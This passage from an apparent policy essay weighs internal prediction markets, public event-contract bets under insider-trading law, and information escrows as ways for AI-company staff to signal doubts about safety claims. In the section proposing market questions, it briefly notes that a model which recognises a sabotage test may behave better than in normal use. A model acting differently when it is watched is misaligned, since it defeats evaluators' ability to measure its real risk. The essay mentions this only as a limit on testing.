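
0.20 × 0.95² + 0.80 × 0.05² = 0.183.

Hanson's market is a chain of scored forecasts. Each trader replaces the previous forecast with her own and receives the difference between the two scores. The engineer gains 138.6 units if the incident happens and loses 17.2 if it doesn't. Her gain or loss is 100 times the change in the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that the rule acts as a market maker when many people trade and as a simple scoring rule when few do.

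Markets handle shared evidence better than private forecasts do. If the engineer has already moved the price to 20% because of a bad test, a colleague who saw the same result and agrees with her can leave the price there. An organiser who collects private forecasts from both of them may count the test twice.

Private forecasts have other advantages over a market that probably matter more here. The engineer's forecast doesn't move a price, so colleagues have no price change to trace to her. The organiser also sees the full range of opinion, whereas a market price of 20% could reflect broad agreement or a single trader's large bet. Participants don't have to keep checking the market either. For a single question put to 200 readers of a risk report, a company would do better to collect private forecasts, provided that someone outside the company holds the names.

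### How accurate company markets have been

Hewlett-Packard tested internal markets with the California Institute of Technology between 1996 and 1999. Chen and Plott's *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (2002) covers 12 forecasts, 11 of them about product sales. The organisers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and created a contract for each range that paid $1 if the result fell in that range. Most traders worked in marketing or finance, and about five researchers joined each market to keep trading active. The company supplied the stakes. Trading ran for a week, at lunchtime and overnight.

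Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the 12 events, and the market's forecast was closer in six of them. For one product, the official forecast was 249, the market's was 230 and sales were 220. For another, the official forecast was 1,838, the market's was 1,794 and sales were 1,152. The market was closer both times, but its second forecast would have been little use, and a market can't supply information that none of its traders has.

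Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company that the published version of their paper calls Firm X. They compared squared forecast errors, which penalise large mistakes heavily.

| Company | Traders | Rewards | What the market competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard, 1996–1999 | 7 to 26 per forecast | Cash | Official sales forecasts | Closer in 6 of 8 |
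| Google, 2005–2007 | 1,465 | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Ranges chosen by product managers | Squared error 27% lower |
| Ford, 2010 | 902 | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | The company's sales forecasters | Squared error 26% lower |
| Firm X, 2008–2013 | 57 | Publicity for the best traders | Ranges and thresholds chosen by experts | Squared error 8% to 9% lower |

Ford provides the hardest test because it plans production around its experts' forecasts. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. Google's product managers had only been asked to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, and may have put in less effort than Ford's experts. At Intel, a system modelled on racetrack betting beat the official sales forecast 59% of the time, according to *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information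 Aggregation*.

These results make it plausible that staff know things official forecasts miss. But the results come mostly from quantities that a company or a statistics office measures every week or month, and serious AI incidents are much rarer.

### Optimism, and how it faded

Google employees trading in the company's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates imply that an "on time" contract trading at 50% paid off only about a quarter of the time. Traders showed no such bias in markets on outside news. Ford's traders were also too optimistic about new car features, and features with lukewarm support from staff never reached the target in focus groups.

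Team members and their friends tended to bet on the optimistic side, perhaps to impress managers or because they believed it. Mood also affected prices. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, contracts on good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher.

Across Google's markets, contracts on the best outcomes were initially overpriced by about 21 points in 2005, but this bias had disappeared by September 2007, when the data ended. Experienced traders and past winners bet against it, while people who lost money tended to stop trading.

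An AI company should expect a similar optimistic bias on safety questions. Its staff often own shares, and an incident, like a missed deadline, reflects badly on the people who built the product. Google's traders became less biased as they learned from quarterly results, but traders betting on rare incidents may not. The optimists would win nearly every time, even if they had badly underestimated the risk. A low price on an incident would therefore be weak reassurance, while a high price would be striking because traders would have reached it despite their bias.

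### Why most of these markets closed

More than two dozen large companies have tried prediction markets, and most soon gave up. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) were much more confident that these markets had failed than about why. Hewlett-Packard's markets seem to have ended with the academic collaboration, and Google's first one ended after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues also blame clumsy software, the difficulty of writing precise and useful questions, and the social friction that candid forecasts can cause. They advised the company that commissioned the review against running an internal market, except for limited uses.

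Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest that executives may dislike having an early measure of a failing project, or may already know about the problem and not want the whole staff to know. The executives who made a safety claim can likewise close the market that an engineer relies on to express her doubts about it.

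Some executives react differently. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior leader for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against success each time. An executive told a company meeting, to laughter, that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and explained that managers had changed their plans for the role. Google filled it that quarter. Managers had learned from the price how little staff believed in the target, without anyone having to say so in a meeting.

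Google's second internal market, Gleangen, drew over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees in its first year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Anthropic also has an internal market, and Kubinec's *Prediction markets* reports that staff at both companies bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. No AI company has publicly described an internal market on a safety question, so the case for one rests on theory and on markets about sales and deadlines.

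### Winnings that nobody can collect

A bet on disaster pays out when money is least useful. Suppose the engineer gives a catastrophe probability p, and thinks that a unit of winnings afterwards would be worth only a fraction v of what it is worth otherwise. She will buy "yes" only while the price is below

pv / (pv + 1 − p).

If p is 20% and v is 1, she buys until the price reaches 20%, as in the earlier trade. She stops at 11% if v is one half, and at 2.4% if v is one tenth. In that last case, executives who read the price as a probability will think she is barely worried. If she expects to be dead, she doesn't buy at all. Hanson notes that, in general, choices alone can't separate a person's beliefs from how much she values money in each outcome. Private forecasts scored after the event have the same problem.

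One way around this problem is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. This works between two people who trust each other to pay, but the lender has to know who the borrower is, so an anonymous engineer couldn't be the borrower.

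A company could also settle the bets early, using the market's own later price instead of the real outcome. Ford switched its car-feature markets to a version of this method. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that prices in such a market can stabilize at many different levels, because traders are guessing what other traders will guess. For example, staff could all converge on 1% because that is the number in the risk report.

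It is more practical to bet on smaller events that would probably come before a catastrophe and that everyone would survive. The price doesn't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe, so someone has to judge how closely the smaller events are connected to it.

### Traders who can change the outcome

A market might tempt people who bet on an incident to cause one, though hardly anyone would sabotage a model for a share in a raffle. The more realistic worry is that the engineer who runs a test, or the manager who decides whether an event counts as "serious", also holds contracts on the result. The company can bar them from trading on that question, but they may be the people who know most about it.

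Managers can also bet to make a launch look safe. Suppose a manager privately agrees that the risk is 20% but wants the market price back at 5%. He buys "no" contracts for 138.6 units of play money and expects a payout of 124.7, so he expects to lose about 14 units. The engineer can profit by pushing the price up again, and in theory such manipulation attracts other informed traders who want to profit from it. Correcting the price this way depends on having enough of these traders with enough play money left in their accounts.

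The engineer can also lose her bet because her warning succeeds. If executives see the price reach 20% and add safeguards that prevent the incident, she loses 17.2 units. The organiser can avoid this by refunding all bets unless the company releases the model as planned. The engineer then neither gains nor loses if executives heed her warning. The price of such a conditional bet needs careful interpretation, because it estimates the risk only in cases where executives chose to go ahead, perhaps after seeing reassuring evidence.

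### Thin markets and the trader's identity

At Hewlett-Packard, participants traded under numbers instead of names, but everyone could see the number attached to each offer and trade. Chen and Plott note that traders could follow one another's behaviour. In the smallest market, which had seven active traders, a colleague would have needed only a few clues to match a number to a person.

An automated market maker lets staff trade without a visible counterparty, but each trade still moves the price. If the price jumps from 5% to 20% an hour after a sabotage test ends, suspicion falls on the few people who saw the result. The organiser can reduce this risk by collecting trades and publishing one new price a week.

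An internal market's trading log puts employees at greater risk than its prices do, because the log would let a company identify who doubted a safety claim and who might have influenced them. Google's managers analysed trading data to see how employees behaved, according to Harrison (2008) in *Google Gets Answers as Staff Bets on GMail, `Star Wars' Success*. Researchers there could match trades to job histories, project teams, friendships and desks. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of one another traded alike.

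Rankings can also expose a doubter. If an engineer suddenly leads the published ranking after an incident, everyone can guess how she bet. A safety market should therefore have no ranking, and an outside operator should hold the accounts. With the blind signatures described for surveys, each eligible employee could open one account without the operator learning whose it is.

### A price as inside information, and as evidence

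An internal betting market can combine what staff know into a secret that no single employee had. If bets based on many small doubts imply a 40% chance that a flagship model will fail its safety review, investors would want to know. A listed company might then have to stop staff from trading its shares, or tell shareholders early. Google avoided this by running no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. Hanson (2007), in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, argues that insider-trading rules may discourage companies from trying such markets at all.

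Restricting the price to a small group would reduce that problem but also remove much of the pressure on executives to respond. If the company shares the price with an independent outside evaluator under a nondisclosure agreement, the evaluator can see the staff's doubt without the public learning of it.

Company lawyers will also consider whether the market's records could be used in lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can generally demand records from the other that are relevant to the dispute and not legally privileged. Suppose a model injures people after its maker called the risk "very low" while staff bets implied a 20% chance. The victims' lawyers would want the full price history, and a court would probably grant them access, though it could keep the records from the public. No reported court decision appears to deal with an internal prediction market.

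A market's prices could come out in a lawsuit, which gives executives a reason not to open one, or to word its questions vaguely. The record helps engineers who doubted a safety rating, because the company could not easily claim later that nobody had. But the trading log might come out too and identify them, so the operator should delete the records linking people to accounts on a schedule fixed in advance. Deleting them once a lawsuit is expected could bring penalties for destroying evidence.

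### Three questions for the engineer's company

Staff could bet on events that would make a "very low" rating of the new model's catastrophic risk more or less credible, although no market can directly settle whether that rating is correct.

Staff could bet on whether the company will withdraw a model, or restrict its use, for a safety reason within 90 days of release. Anyone with access to the model can check the outcome, and such events are common enough to give a meaningful price. The bet doesn't cover harm that the company fails to notice or decides to tolerate. It could also make a careful company that restricts a model over a minor fault look worse than a reckless one that leaves a dangerous model alone. Executives who decide whether to withdraw or restrict the model should not trade.

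*If an outside evaluator repeats the sabotage test before 1 March, will the model exceed the failure rate stated in the risk report?* The organiser would refund all bets if the evaluator didn't run the test. This question comes closest to the engineer's unpublished evidence, and staff can't easily influence the result. But it covers only the dangers that the test measures, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in normal use. The wording could also reveal a confidential test, so only people who already know of it should see the question.

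Staff could bet on whether the company's next risk report will give a named model a higher risk rating than it has now. The published report would settle the bet within months, and companies do raise their ratings, as Anthropic did for misalignment in August 2026. Naming the model prevents a stronger successor from deciding the bet. But the bet is about what the company will admit, which may differ from the actual danger. An engineer who thinks the risk is high, but also thinks her managers will never say so, does best by betting "no", which will look like confidence in the model.

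## Why betting on a public market is treated as insider trading

If the engineer's company runs no internal market, she could bet on a public one. Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known prediction markets, sell similar contracts, called event contracts, which pay $1 each in real money. Betting real money would make her doubt harder to fake than betting play money, and everyone could see the price move. But in 2026 American prosecutors began charging people who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on Polymarket, including a software engineer at Google.

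### Whom an insider trader deceives

No US statute defines insider trading. Courts derived the offence from the general ban on fraud in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The trader must use material non-public information, meaning facts not yet public that would matter to a reasonable trader. Prosecutors must also show that the trader deceived someone to whom the trader owed a duty, because knowing more than the other side is not fraud in itself.

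Under the classical theory of insider trading, a company's directors and employees owe a duty to its shareholders, so they must either reveal what they know or refrain from trading its shares. The theory doesn't cover outsiders. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting, because he owed no duty to the people who sold him their shares.

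The misappropriation theory covers many of those outsiders because it is based on a duty to the source of the information rather than to shareholders. The Supreme Court accepted it in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997). James O'Hagan was a lawyer whose firm represented a company planning to buy Pillsbury, and he made more than $4.3 million on Pillsbury shares and options. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but he deceived his own firm and its client by secretly using their information. Because the fraud lies in the secrecy, someone who tells the source in advance that he will trade does not commit this offence, though he may breach some other duty.

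### How Rule 180.1 reaches event contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures and other derivatives. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave it a fraud provision worded almost exactly like section 10(b). The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) put that provision into effect as Rule 180.1. The agency modelled the rule on Rule 10b-5 and said that court decisions on the older rule would guide but not control it.

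The classical theory is hard to apply to event contracts because they have no shareholders. Congress also barred the CFTC from creating a general duty to disclose non-public information before trading. A grain company, for example, can hedge its own harvest without disclosing its size, because it obtained that information lawfully and is not deceiving anyone who entrusted it with a secret.

The misappropriation theory carries over well. To prove a case against the engineer, the government would have to show that:

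1. the contract she bought was a swap or another product the rule covers;
2. she had material non-public information;
3. she owed its source, her employer, a duty of trust and confidence;
4. she intentionally or recklessly deceived her employer by using the information to trade.

The least settled of these points is whether her contract is a swap. The statutory definition includes a contract that pays out on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read broadly, that covers almost any event people bet on.

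### OpenAI's dismissal and the Google charges

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, so the company could act without settling whether the bets were legally swaps. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets, and no public charges appear to have followed.

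Outsiders had already noticed suspicious trading. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, found that 13 new accounts had bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look for such patterns. However, a pattern doesn't prove that an account belongs to an employee.

The Google case is much better documented. Every December Google publishes "Year in Search", a list of the year's top trending searches, and Polymarket offered contracts on who would lead it. Prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland, looked up the unpublished results and bet on them under the name AlphaRaccoon. According to the allegations summarized in Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*, he opened the data on about 15 October 2025 and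 began betting the next day. On 27 November he looked again and learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar. About three hours later he bet on d4vd, when Polymarket prices put his chances near zero.

*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that Spagnuolo risked about $2.75 million on his bets and made about $1.2 million. In May 2026 prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, which carries up to 10 years in prison, and with wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The CFTC filed a civil case the same day. His duty of confidentiality is easy to identify because he had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality policies. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the tool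 he used was open to all employees but that the bets were a serious breach of policy. Information can therefore be confidential even when every employee can look it up, and far fewer people can read an unredacted risk report.

The wire-fraud charge requires proof that Google's data was property. In 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive of the digital-art marketplace OpenSea who had traded on its homepage plans. The court held that confidential business information is property only if it has commercial value to the company. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) observes that prosecutors drafted the Google complaint to meet this test, and that the commodities-fraud charge does not have to meet it. An engineer who used a bad sabotage-test result to place a bet could make Chastain's argument if the result had no commercial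 value to her company, but she would still face the commodities-fraud charge.

In September 2026, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), which quotes Wired, reports his three main arguments: his bets were not swaps, American law does not reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and the data had no commercial value to Google. No ruling appears to be public. An employee betting from San Francisco would find the second argument much harder to make.

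A court may rule on the swaps question sooner in another case. Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, allegedly made more than $400,000 by betting on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, after helping to plan the operation that captured him. In October his lawyers argued that this was gambling with no direct economic consequence, and Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth. She also pointed out that Polymarket's users agree not to bet on inside information (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). The court left the question of swaps for the trial, which Garnett had set for 7 December (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

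Judges elsewhere disagree about the definition of a swap, mostly in cases about whether states may apply their gambling laws to prediction markets. Kalshi has won in one federal appeals court and lost in another, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. In November a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that sports contracts on Novig, a smaller platform, were not swaps. There is a stronger case for treating a contract on an AI incident as a swap than a contract on a football match or a list of popular searches, because the withdrawal of a widely used model would cost many businesses money.

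New rules are at an early stage. In a 2026 advisory, the CFTC listed misappropriation of confidential information among the offences it can pursue on regulated event markets. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the agency has also given advance notice of proposed rules on event contracts, which only invites comment. In June, a leading platform said it would make some users verify their employer before trading in markets especially open to insider trading. Companies can act faster than regulators, and Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises them to extend their trading policies to event contracts and to treat product launches and cybersecurity incidents as confidential information.

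### Where the analogy holds for a doubting employee

Comparing an engineer who doubts a safety claim to an insider trader assumes that she has non-public information, has a duty to keep it confidential, trades on it, and gains from the trade. The table covers the case where her doubt is based on withheld test results.

| Act | Non-public information | Duty | Trade | Gain | Insider-trading risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
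| Bet on a public market | Yes | Yes, to her employer | Yes | Yes, if she is right | High if the contract is a swap |
| Play-money bet inside the company | Yes | Yes, but the employer invites this use | Only in play money | A small prize at most | Very low |
| Sale of company shares | Yes | Yes, to shareholders | Yes | She avoids a loss | High if the information is material |
| Unpaid public probability estimate | Yes | Yes, to her employer | No | No | Low |
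| Escrowed statement | Yes | Yes, to her employer | No | No | Low |

If her doubt came only from the published system card, the first premise would fail in every row. But she would have trouble proving that the card was her only source, because access logs show which confidential files she opened. The government's case against Spagnuolo relies on comparing such records with the times of his bets.

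The employee could promise her winnings to charity to show that she isn't betting out of greed, but this probably wouldn't protect her, because she would still have secretly used her employer's information to trade. Losing the bet is no defence either, because Rule 180.1 also forbids attempts.

An unpaid estimate is different because she doesn't trade at all. The closest precedent is *Dirks v. SEC* (1983). In 1973 Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance group Equity Funding, told the financial analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had invented much of its business. Dirks investigated and urged the Wall Street Journal to report the fraud, but it didn't at the time. He also discussed what he had learned with clients, who sold more than $16 million of Equity Funding stock. The Supreme Court held that Dirks had not broken the law, because Secrist had not breached a duty to shareholders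 for personal benefit. Secrist wanted to expose the fraud and received nothing for the information.

An engineer who publishes a probability to warn people, and has not bet on it, is in a similar position to Secrist. She may still have broken her confidentiality agreement, since her number can reveal what the tests found. She would also be in serious trouble if she sent the number to her brother to bet on. In *Salman v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court treated a tip to a relative who trades as a personal benefit to the tipper. An escrowed statement carries a similar risk, because the third party and its staff could trade on it before its release.

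### The argument for letting insiders trade

Henry Manne, an American legal scholar, made the classic case for insider trading in *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966). He argued that when insiders buy on good news or sell on bad, the price moves towards the level it would reach if everyone knew what they know. Investors then trade at fairer prices, and the price changes gradually instead of jumping when the news is announced. Manne also thought trading profits were a good way to reward the people who create a company's value.

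Hanson, who devised the pricing formula that many internal markets use, applies the first argument to prediction markets. People use stock markets to raise money and save for retirement as well as to estimate what a company is worth. The main public benefit of a prediction market is the forecast, so excluding the best-informed traders defeats its purpose.

This argument has some force in the engineer's case. Suppose a public contract puts the chance of a serious incident at 5%, and she thinks it is 20%. If her bet moves the price to 20%, regulators and customers learn that someone with money at stake disagrees with the company, without her describing any tests. A daily price quoted in newspapers is also harder for a company to ignore than an anonymous letter.

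Manne also answered the objection about duty, arguing that a company could permit its staff to trade. The misappropriation theory would then not apply, because nobody would be deceiving the company. But AI companies have not given that permission, and the engineer accepted her job on those terms. Public danger can justify breaking a promise of secrecy, and whistleblower laws allow for this. But a bet is a poor way to do it, because she profits without giving any regulator the facts needed to prevent the harm.

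Betting also gives the employee a reason to want the incident to happen. At 5 cents a contract, $1,000 buys 20,000 contracts, which pay $20,000 if it does. She would probably not sabotage a model for a $19,000 profit, but she would have a motive to delay telling her managers about a danger, because she would earn most by trading before anyone else knew of it.

Her profit would come from other traders. In an event contract, one side gains what the other loses, apart from fees, so the $1.2 million that Spagnuolo allegedly made came from people who did not know the results. Manne's defenders reply that those people chose to bet and would have lost to someone anyway. Some would have, but insiders also make the market worse for everyone else.

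Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed why in 1985. Imagine a dealer who thinks an incident has a 5% chance and must quote prices to strangers. Some traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If a tenth of them are insiders, a buyer appears 55% of the time when the incident is coming and 45% of the time when it is not. The dealer should therefore charge a buyer

0.05 × 0.55 / (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.45) = 6.0 cents,

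and by the same reasoning should pay a seller 4.1 cents. If half the traders are insiders, the dealer has to charge 13.6 cents and pay only 1.7. Ordinary traders then stay away, and the market has too few of them left to produce a useful price.

It is also hard to tell why a price moved. A jump from 5% to 20% might reflect the engineer's reading of a sabotage test, a rumour on social media, or a rival company trying to cause alarm. A regulator can't tell from the price which model is affected. Honest insiders can also mislead a market. The data Spagnuolo allegedly saw in October favoured Lamar, so if his early bets moved prices at all, they moved them away from the eventual result.

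Legal risk makes the price even harder to interpret. An engineer who respects her duties will not bet, while a dishonest colleague might, so observers can't tell whether a low price means that insiders are unworried or that they are not betting. A public bet has few advantages as a signal of doubt over an unpaid estimate, which carries less legal risk and lets the engineer include her name and reasoning with the number.

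### Selling shares as a sign of doubt

Private AI companies often arrange for staff to sell shares to selected investors. Rule 10b-5 applies to private shares as well as listed ones, so staff cannot lawfully use such a sale to avoid a loss that only insiders can foresee.

Outsiders would learn very little even from a lawful sale of shares. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of staff sell when a safety claim is unsound and 30% sell when it is sound, because many want to buy a house or diversify their savings. Someone who thought the claim had a 10% chance of being unsound should raise that only to 13% after hearing that an employee had sold, about the same increase as an unverified anonymous note would justify. Josef Lakonishok and Inmoo Lee found in 2001 that purchases by American company insiders helped to predict share prices, while their sales did not.

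Safety and share value are also different. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares, less than the $10.3 billion the company had authorised. CNBC reported that people inside the company saw the shortfall as a vote of confidence in its future. But an employee could have kept every share and still thought OpenAI's models were dangerous, if she expected revenue to keep growing.

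### When the company sells shares to the public

Google, Microsoft and Meta are listed or belong to listed groups. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic had made a securities filing by October 2026, according to the news site Infobae. A company preparing its first American share sale can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially and need not publish it until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. A company such as OpenAI could therefore have filed without the public knowing.

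Once a company's shares are publicly traded, staff doubts may become market-sensitive. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. Suppose the engineer's test results raise the chance that the company will withdraw its main model from 5% to 20%, and a withdrawal would cut the share price by 30%. The expected loss is 15% × 30%, or 4.5% of the company's value, which investors would want to know about. The same results would matter less at a company with many other businesses, though Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023 after its chatbot made a factual error in an advertisement.

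Companies therefore watch their employees' trades. Many allow staff with access to sensitive information to sell only in set periods, often after a company lawyer approves the sale. Directors and senior officers must also report their trades publicly within two business days. Staff can schedule sales in advance under a written plan if they have no inside information when they adopt it. Ordinary employees must then wait at least 30 days before the first sale. Selling under such a plan protects the engineer, but outsiders can't infer from the sale any doubt she formed after adopting the plan.

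Listing also increases the company's legal risk from overstating safety. Rule 10b-5 already forbids the company from misleading investors while it is private. Once it is public, far more people can sue, and those who bought shares under a prospectus containing a material false statement need not prove that the company meant to deceive them. A system card is not part of the prospectus, but if the company repeats the card's safety rating there, or uses the card to reassure investors, the safety claim becomes a statement about the value of its shares.

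"Very low risk" is an opinion, and *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) sets the test for when an opinion in a prospectus misleads investors. A company is liable if it does not hold the opinion, or if it omits facts about the opinion's basis and the omission makes the statement misleading to a reasonable reader. In an example close to the engineer's situation, the Court said a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful need not mention that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Likewise, investors probably have no right to hear about one doubting engineer. They would have a much better claim if most of the testing team had rejected the rating, or if the company had said its experts agreed when it knew they did not.

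Aggregated doubts therefore matter more at a listed company than at a private one. If 60 of 200 readers reject a risk rating in an anonymous survey, the result is evidence that executives knew of the disagreement when they reassured investors. Company lawyers may then object to the survey, as they might to an internal market, or ask for a more careful rating. The SEC's rule against selective disclosure would still let the company show the results to an outside evaluator that has agreed to keep them confidential. If the engineer believes a safety claim has misled investors, she can report it to the SEC without trading.

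## Escrowed statements released when a condition is met

Surveys and betting markets depend on someone else to ask the question. With an escrow, the engineer writes down her doubt when she first has it and decides in advance when others may read it. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes the general arrangement, in which a person gives sensitive information to a trusted intermediary, the escrow agent, who forwards it only to the recipients and under the conditions set beforehand. The agent could be a nonprofit, a law firm or a program running on several servers.

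### The cost of speaking first

Ayres and Unkovic developed the idea mainly for sexual harassment at universities. Many victims would support someone else's complaint but won't make the first one, because a lone accuser is easy to discredit and can't know whether anyone will follow. Economists call this the penguin problem, after hungry penguins that wait at the edge of the ice, each hoping another will jump in and find out whether there is a killer whale. Some victims also doubt their own judgement of what happened, and would feel surer if they knew others had objected. The engineer has both problems, because she could lose her job as the only objector and she may have misread the evidence.

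In an allegation escrow, the agent holds each complaint until it has a set number against the same person, then forwards them all together. A depositor knows that nobody will act on her complaint alone, though not whether it is the first or the last one needed. Her employer may still retaliate after the release, but it will have several complainants to deal with.

Escrow also makes the complaints more credible. If three engineers publish their doubts in the same week, executives can suspect that two of them copied the first. Engineers who use escrow can't see earlier deposits, so they can't copy them unless they collude.

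Escrows can also reduce the number of complaints heard. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university in which each harasser had between one and four victims, using figures based on informal guesses by professors and students. When 10% of victims were willing to complain directly, adding an escrow raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%. When 70% were willing, it lowered the chance slightly, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some people who would have complained directly instead put their complaints in escrow, where they were never matched.

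Even in the simulation's favourable case, nearly 75% of deposits went unmatched when release required two deposits, and 97.1% went unmatched when it required three. Ayres and Unkovic therefore prefer a threshold of two. But a risk report can have dozens of readers, so a threshold of three is easier to reach than in their simulation.

### Release by number, date or event

An agent can release a statement when it has enough matching ones, on a set date, or after a named event.

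A matching condition ensures that the engineer's statement is not released alone, but it also means the statement will never be released if she is the only person who knows about the problem. The agent must also decide what counts as a match. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of one student who reports a professor's crude jokes and another who reports a demand for sex. If the agent forwards both reports, the second student is nearly as exposed as if she had complained alone. A doubt about a model's biological-weapons rating and a doubt about its sabotage rating are a similarly poor match.

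Setting a release date guarantees that the statement will come out, as when public figures give papers to an archive that will open them in a set year. If the engineer chooses a date 90 days after launch, it is also harder to connect her statement with the test that prompted it. But she may be the only doubter when the statement is released, and the company may already have fixed the problem.

Event conditions are common in the software business, where a developer deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the developer goes bankrupt. The engineer could choose a serious accident as her event. Her statement would then help an inquiry by showing that someone had doubts beforehand, but it could not prevent that accident. Or she could choose the company repeating its safety claim, for example by giving the same model the same rating in its next risk report or in testimony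 to legislators. The statement would then reach people while they were relying on the claim. The company could keep it sealed by correcting the rating, which is what she wants.

The agent could also let depositors choose their own thresholds. Suppose five people deposit statements in turn and ask for release once there are 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 statements, respectively. The agent releases nothing until the fifth deposit, when it can release every statement except the one from the person who asked for 99. Ayres and Unkovic think this would attract cautious people but would be hard to explain. In this example, the person who asked for two would have to wait for the fifth deposit.

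### Three deposits from thirty readers

Suppose that thirty people have read a risk report, and that each has a 10% chance of doubting it and depositing a statement. If they decide independently, the chance of exactly j deposits is

C(30, j) × 0.10^j × 0.90^(30 − j),

where C(30, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from thirty. This gives a 4% chance of no deposits, 14% of one and 23% of two. The remaining 59% is the chance of three or more.

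| Chance that each reader deposits | Two or more deposits | Three or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 18% |
| 5% | 45% | 19% | 2% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 4% | 0.1% |

If readers deposit statements at a rate of 10% when a safety claim is unsound and 2.5% when it is sound, three deposits are about 15 times as likely when the claim is unsound. A decision-maker who initially saw a 10% chance that the claim was unsound should raise that estimate to 63% after three deposits.

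That is too high if all thirty rely on the same report. With the earlier figures, the confidential evidence looks bad in five out of seven unsound cases and one out of seven sound ones. Suppose readers deposit at the 10% rate if it looks bad and at the 2.5% rate if it doesn't. The chance of reaching three deposits is then 43% for an unsound claim and 12% for a sound one. Three deposits would raise the probability that the claim is unsound from 10% to only 29%, but the probability that the evidence looks bad from 20% to 79%. When the agent releases three statements, a decision-maker therefore has a strong reason to ask for the evidence and a weaker one to conclude that the model is dangerous.

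If the agent releases nothing, the decision-maker learns little. On the same assumptions, the probability that the claim is unsound falls from 10% to about 7% with a threshold of three, and to 9% with a threshold of five. Even if every reader has a 10% chance of depositing, a threshold of five leaves a 78% chance that at least one person has deposited a doubt that nobody will read. Outsiders also can't tell whether a deposit rate is as low as 2.5% because few readers have doubts, or because 10% have doubts and only a quarter of those trust the escrow.

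The engineer's chances are better than those in the table because she has already made one deposit. She needs only two of her 29 colleagues to join her, and the chance of that is 80% at the 10% rate and 16% at the 2.5% rate.

A company could use the threshold to look for doubters. If two loyal employees deposit false statements and the agent then releases three, the company knows that a third person has doubts. Ayres and Unkovic would discourage this by sending matched complaints to the authorities instead of introducing the depositors to one another. They also lean towards banning withdrawals for a year or two, so that nobody can make a deposit just to see what happens. That rule suits safety claims less well, because an engineer may change her mind after the company fixes the model.

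### Callisto's matching system

The longest test of an allegation escrow comes from Callisto, an American nonprofit for survivors of sexual assault. Its Callisto Campus website let students write a time-stamped record, send it to their college, or have the college notified only if another student named the same perpetrator.

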